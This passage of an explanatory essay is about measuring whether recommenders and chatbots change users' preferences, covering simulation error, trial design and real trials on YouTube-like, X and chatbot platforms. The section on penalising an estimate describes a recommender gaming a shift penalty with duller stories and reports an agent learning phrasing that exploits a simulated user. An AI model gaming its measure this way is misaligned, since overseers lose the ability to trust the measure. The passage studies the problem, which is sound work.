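Both models predict every choice in the logs equally well, and both would correctly predict the choices of people who had used the newest-first feed since January. But under one model the app changed nobody's preferences, and under the other it changed them a great deal. Their predictions differ only in the third row, a case the logs don't include.

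Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small, deliberately chosen errors in a model of human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the values inferred from it. This might happen with a logit model, which infers values from the log-odds of a choice. If someone opens politics 99% of the time, the log-odds are 4.6, and at 99.9% they are 6.9, so a prediction error of 0.9 percentage points changes the inferred value by half. Near 50%, an error of the same size would hardly change it. Hong and colleagues also find reasonable assumptions under which the error in the inferred values grows only in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model is still worthwhile.

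*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops Carroll and colleagues' assumption that the choice model is known. Its method learns how behaviour relates to goals from tasks where researchers already know what people are trying to achieve. The reading app, for example, could pay users to find particular stories and study how they search. But people may search differently when paid to find a story than when browsing for pleasure, and nobody can supply the correct answer for how much each user likes politics.

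*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, the Netflix study, uses data from real users and checks its model against a randomised experiment. That check is a much stronger test than predicting held-out choices, but it didn't show whether the model had recovered anyone's tastes.

*Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) compares recommendation algorithms on synthetic and real data by how far they lead users away from their initial preferences. It found that algorithms with high click rates sometimes got them by prompting users to choose items they hadn't originally favoured. Using initial preferences as the standard avoids simulating a baseline, but it would count the effect of an election campaign as manipulation. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes another approach, which learns from data what causes preferences to change but deals mainly with causes outside the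 recommender.

According to *UserArena* (2026), existing datasets and simulators rarely record what real users see and do throughout long sessions. Researchers also rarely test whether a simulated comparison of two policies gives the same result as a live experiment on a platform.

### Errors that grow with each simulated step

A rollout feeds its own predictions back in as if they were data, so an early mistake affects every later step. Suppose each step adds a new error of up to 1 point and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After H steps, the total error can reach 1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1) points:

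| L | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 1.2 | 7.4 points | 26 points |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result that the error grows roughly as L^H when L is above 1. In the reading app, L could be below 1 if people's interest tends to return to its usual level, but personalisation could push it above 1. For example, if the simulation wrongly has a user open a politics story, the simulated app shows her more politics, which makes another wrong opening more likely.

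Predictions of real behaviour can deteriorate quickly. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned model of how users respond to rewards for watching advertisements. The model's predictions were substantially worse after one or two simulated steps, so the researchers used one-step rollouts in their main method.

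*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that most methods of this kind stop simulating after 1 to 20 steps. It argues that longer rollouts can work if the simulation stops once the model becomes too uncertain. Stopping early is reasonable when training a system, but it may leave an auditor without an answer, because simulating one visit a day from January to June takes about 150 steps. Simulating a month at a time would take only five steps, but each would have to summarise everything a user saw in a month.

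*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that small mistakes about how users respond can produce misleading conclusions about their long-term welfare. It recommends evaluating simulators themselves as models, for example by checking whether events they predict with 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.

### Penalising an estimate

Carroll and colleagues propose using estimated shifts in training, as they did for the penalised recommender. But the penalty depends on the estimated shift, which is the true shift plus an error. Training tries many policies and keeps those that score well, so it can favour policies that make the error more negative without changing the true shift.

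In the logit example, a page with three politics stories and seven others reached a 60% share for politics when each politics story became 1.25 more valuable to users. Suppose the reading app caused this change, and its developers add a penalty for shifting users' tastes, estimated with a model that treats all politics stories as equally good. The app could respond by choosing duller politics stories, each worth 1.25 less than those it showed in January. Users would then open politics 30% of the time, as they did in January, and the estimated shift would be zero, even though their stronger taste for politics remained. The app might lose some engagement on these pages, but its score would still improve if the penalty had been larger than that loss.

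There is a faint sign of this problem in Carroll and colleagues' results. They trained one penalised recommender on the true simulated users and another on the learned model of those users:

| Penalised recommender trained on | Estimated sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|
| True simulated users | 14.87 | 16.05 |
| Learned model of users | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The recommender trained on the learned model scores better under that model but is actually slightly worse, though the difference could come from chance variation between training runs. The penalty still had most of its intended effect, since an unpenalised recommender trained on the learned model had a true sum of only 3.36. But these recommenders had only six kinds of slate to choose from. A recommender choosing from millions of stories, or an assistant that writes its own replies, would have many more ways to exploit a flaw in the estimate.

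*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which an AI agent learned by talking to a simulated user. A language model played the user, with a setting that made its replies very predictable. The agent kept scoring well with that simulated user while its performance on a separate test got worse. The researchers conclude that it had learned phrasing that drew favourable replies from that particular model. Making the simulated user's replies more varied reduced the problem.

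*Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests training several models and treating disagreement between them as a warning that they are extrapolating too far. This would catch some errors in an estimated shift, but it would miss the dull politics stories if every model had been built on the assumption that all politics stories are equally good.

Even with a perfect estimate, developers would still have to decide which shifts in preferences to penalise. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for an AI system that can influence what people want, and found that each either could fail to prevent undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

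The app's developers need a measure that played no part in training to find out whether a penalty has reduced the shift or only the estimate. They could show a random sample of users a test page in June, with stories that editors have matched to January's in quality. If 60% open politics on that page while the estimated shift is zero, the penalty has failed. If the developers then added the result to the penalty, the next version of the app would be trained to do well on that page too, and they would need a new test.

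## Running a trial that can detect a changed preference

A test page in June can show that the app's users now choose differently from how they did in January. To find out whether the app caused this, an auditor also needs people who spent the same months with a different feed. Suppose the reading app recruits 20,000 people who have never used it, and gives each of them either its personalised feed or a newest-first feed from January to June. The auditor would take these steps in order:

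| Step | False reading it removes | False reading it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure preferences before people first use the app | People who always liked politics look like converts | An election raises interest, and the app gets the credit |
| 2. Assign each person to a feed at random | The election looks like an effect of the app | People open more politics only because their feed contains more of it |
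| 3. Log every page | A page full of politics looks like a taste for politics | A label or a high position looks like a taste for politics |
| 4. Test both groups on the same unlabelled page | Differences between the two feeds' pages look like differences in taste | One group opens politics because it thinks the news affects its rent |
| 5. Ask both groups what they believe, and correct errors | A changed belief looks like a changed taste | An interest left over from this morning's reading looks lasting |
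| 6. Test again after several weeks without either feed | A passing interest looks lasting | The groups differ only because different people dropped out |
| 7. Report bounds | A figure that depends on who dropped out looks exact | An influence that reached both groups looks like no effect |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but chance can still leave them unequal. The January test shows whether it did, and the analyst can use the results to make the estimate more precise.

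Researchers can also use the logs to check whether the two feeds differed. If both contained about the same amount of politics, we would learn little about what a politics-heavy feed does from a trial that found no effect.

### The reading app's results

Suppose the test page has one politics story and one football story, in random order and without labels. Everyone takes the test in January and again in July, after four weeks without either feed. In June, 2,000 people from each group take it as it is, and another 2,000 from each group first read the same checked facts about the rent vote. In July everyone reads those facts first. The table shows the share who open politics:

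| | Personalised feed | Newest-first feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page, January | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Test page, January | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Ordinary page, June | 60% | 34% | 26 points |
| Test page, June | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Test page after reading the facts, June | 48% | 37% | 11 points |
| Test page after reading the facts, July | 45% | 36% | 9 points |

In June, the groups differ by 26 points on their ordinary pages but by only 14 on the test page, so nearly half of the difference came from what the feeds contained and how they presented it. The difference falls to 11 points when both groups have the same facts, and to 9 after the break. Chance could explain either of these two falls, but not the remaining 9 points, which have a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

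But not everyone comes back in July. Suppose 9,000 people from the personalised group take the last test, and 8,500 from the newest-first group. The effect then depends on what the auditor assumes about the others:

| Assumption about people who dropped out | Effect of the personalised feed |
|---|---|
| None | −5 to +20 points |
| Anyone who would return after the newest-first feed would also return after the personalised one | +6 to +12 points |
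| They would have chosen like the rest of their group | +9 points |

The second row uses *Lee bounds*. Under this method's assumption, the personalised group contains about 500 extra people who would have dropped out if given the other feed. The auditor doesn't know who they are, but can work out the two extreme cases. In the personalised group, 4,050 people opened politics. If all 500 extra people did, the share among the rest is 3,550/8,500, or about 42%. If none did, it is 4,050/8,500, or about 48%. Subtracting the newest-first group's 36% from each share gives the range.

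These results would support the conclusion that, among new users who would have stayed in the trial with either feed, the personalised feed raised the share who choose politics over football by about 6 to 12 points compared with the newest-first feed, and that this lasted at least four weeks. Sampling error widens the range slightly. The rise from 30% to 60% wouldn't show that the app doubled people's interest in politics. Interest also rose by 6 points among people with the newest-first feed, perhaps because of the election.

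### How real trials compare

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube that the researchers built. In three of the experiments, participants saw a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A "balanced" recommender offered two videos from each side of the issue. A "slanted" one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people a series of videos that either became more extreme or didn't. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes.

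The slanted recommender changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 5 percentage points more often than with the balanced recommender, and conservatives chose them 13 points less often, according to an earlier paper on three of the experiments, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023).

However, the menu alone could have produced a change of about 12 points. Someone who picks at random from the slanted menus has a 75% chance of first choosing a video from the same side as the opening one. The chance falls to 62.5%, 56% and 53% for the next three choices, because each menu favours the side of the last video watched. The average over the four choices is about 62%, compared with 50% on the balanced menus.

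Attitudes hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the slanted recommender had only two statistically significant effects, both in the third experiment. It moved conservatives by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The experiments measured behaviour and stated policy preferences, but didn't separate those preferences from beliefs, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Participants also never chose from a common set of videos afterwards, so we can't tell whether their taste in videos changed. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects of longer exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups.

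*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial, which lasted seven weeks on average. In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. 4,965 people completed the trial. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on these views. Neither switch detectably changed people's party loyalties or their hostility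 to the other party.

The researchers also found that about 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end of the trial, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This could be a menu effect, because the algorithm shows posts from accounts that users don't yet follow. Asking people to rank policy areas by importance comes closer to measuring a preference, and those who switched gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. But a person may rank crime higher because she now believes it is rising, and the trial didn't test for that.

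A chatbot has less control over what people see, because a subject usually has to come up before the chatbot can address it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a purpose-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly chose 1,422 of the voters and secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and eight weeks later 632 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their views.

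The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On an index of three questions, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The conversation logs help explain the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because the effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations after the researchers adjusted for people who never encountered the arguments. The covert messages were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

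Timing may also matter, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while the covert arguments could have come weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last week. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern is what we would expect if the effect fades. So some of the 21 points may be a temporary shift.

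In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that spoke favourably of it. The effect on their views fell from 0.168 standard deviations at first to 0.101 three weeks later. Both tests measured stated preferences or opinions without separating them from beliefs about the facts.

All three trials randomised the policy, but each left out some of the other steps:

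| | Liu and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement before the trial | Policy views, a week earlier | Party loyalty and use of X, but not views on policy or current events | Views on basic income, during ordinary use |
| Record of what people saw | Every set of recommendations | First 100 posts in each feed, for about one in eight people | Every conversation |
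| Choice from a common menu | No, only a common survey | No, only a common survey | No, only a common survey |
| Correction of beliefs | No | No | No |
| Retest after a break | A week later in two experiments, but the researchers didn't analyse it | No | Planned for four weeks later, then cancelled |

### Looking for influence in public ratings

Researchers outside a company often can't randomise what its users see, so some of them look for signs of influence in public data. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to study whether Amazon's recommendations had made preferences harder to change. He used a measure called *Barrier-to-Exit*, which has three steps:

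1. For each period, multiply each of a reader's ratings by how well the book fits a category, such as thrillers, and add up the results.
2. Work out her normal range for that category, which is the average of her recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations.
3. If her score goes from above the range to below it, count this as a change of preference. The barrier is the sum of her scores in between.

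Suppose a reader's score for thrillers rises above her normal range, is 4, 8 and 5 in the next three periods, and then drops below the range. Her barrier is the sum of those three scores, 17. After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years.

The data can't show that Amazon's recommendations made preferences harder to change, because they don't include the recommendations. A reader may have taken longer to give up thrillers because Amazon kept suggesting them, or because publishers brought out better ones. The data also lack a comparison group of similar readers who saw different recommendations or none.

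The measure also exists only for people who did change, about 50,000 of the roughly 15 million users in the data. If Amazon's recommendations kept someone reading thrillers permanently, the measure would never count her. Stronger influence could therefore lower the average barrier by removing the people who found it hardest to change. Because the barrier is a sum of ratings, it would also rise by 10% if everyone's ratings rose by 10%, even if nobody's preferences changed. Rystrøm acknowledges that the study offers no "smoking gun" and that ratings are only a small part of people's interaction with Amazon's recommender.

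*Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct approach for an auditor who can run the recommender. The auditor changes a limited number of a user's recorded ratings and checks whether a given item can then appear in the user's recommendations. This would show how hard it is for a thriller reader to get other books recommended, but not whether she wants them.

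### What randomisation can't fix

**Earlier exposure.** The reading app's trial used new users, but most trials on existing platforms can't. In the trial on X, 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching it off had no effect on these participants' views partly because they kept following accounts they had found through it. Data from people who switched to the algorithm during the trial give some support for this: by the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who never switched. A chronological feed therefore still reflects the algorithm's influence if the algorithm helped choose whom the user follows.

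This explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but these users may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

The reading app could get an equally misleading result by testing only existing users. Suppose it switches half of them to the newest-first feed in June, and 45% of each half choose politics on the July test page. This would show only that a few weeks on the newest-first feed don't reverse any change the app had already caused.

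**Spillover between users.** Comparing two groups in a trial assumes that neither affects the other. Akpinar and colleagues point out that a recommender learns from everyone, so each person's recommendations also depend on other users' data. If the baseline were last year's ranking rule, retrained on clicks from both groups, the personalised group's taste for politics would soon affect what the baseline group saw. The remedy is again to train each version only on its own group's clicks.

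The AI system can still influence users who get a newest-first feed. If editors notice that politics gets more clicks and publish more of it, both groups see more of it. Users also talk to each other. If this spillover raised the newest-first group's July figure from 33% to 36%, the measured effect would be 9 points instead of the true 12.

The app could limit spillover by giving everyone in a city the same feed, but this makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose there are 20 cities with 1,000 users each, and 1% of the variation in people's choices is between cities. The 20,000 users then provide only about as much information as 1,800 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from about 1.4 points to 4.5.

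Similar dropout rates are reassuring but don't prove that the same kinds of people left each group. In the covert-persuasion trial, 81% of each group answered the final survey, and Velez and colleagues found no sign that the groups differed in who answered. Without assumptions about the missing 19%, though, the estimated effect was 1 point but the true effect could be anywhere from about −18 to +20 points. Lee bounds would be very narrow here because the response rates were almost equal, but they assume that the treatment didn't drive some people away while persuading others to stay.

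The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X trial works, suggests that deep political identities may take much longer to shift than a trial of several weeks allows. If a feed raised the share of people who prefer politics by half a percentage point a month, a two-month trial with 10,000 people in each group would probably miss the 1-point effect because the margin of error would be 1.4 points. After five years at the same rate, the effect would be 30 points. The app could keep a small random group of new users on the newest-first feed for years, but dropout and spillover would then have more time to build up.

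None of these trials has a comparison group free of AI influence. People on the newest-first feed still use search engines, social media and chatbots, and so does everyone during the four-week break. The control group in the covert-persuasion trial also used a chatbot, and participants who already had an AI assistant could bring instructions and preferences over from it. That trial therefore measured the effect of a secret instruction to persuade, not the effect of using a chatbot.

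The reading app's 9 points are likewise the effect of one feed compared with another, among people whom other systems also influence. If people who find the newest-first feed dull spend more time on a video platform that recommends politics, their interest in politics may rise too. The trial would still correctly estimate the effect of choosing one feed over the other, but it would understate how much the personalised feed changes people compared with using no recommenders.
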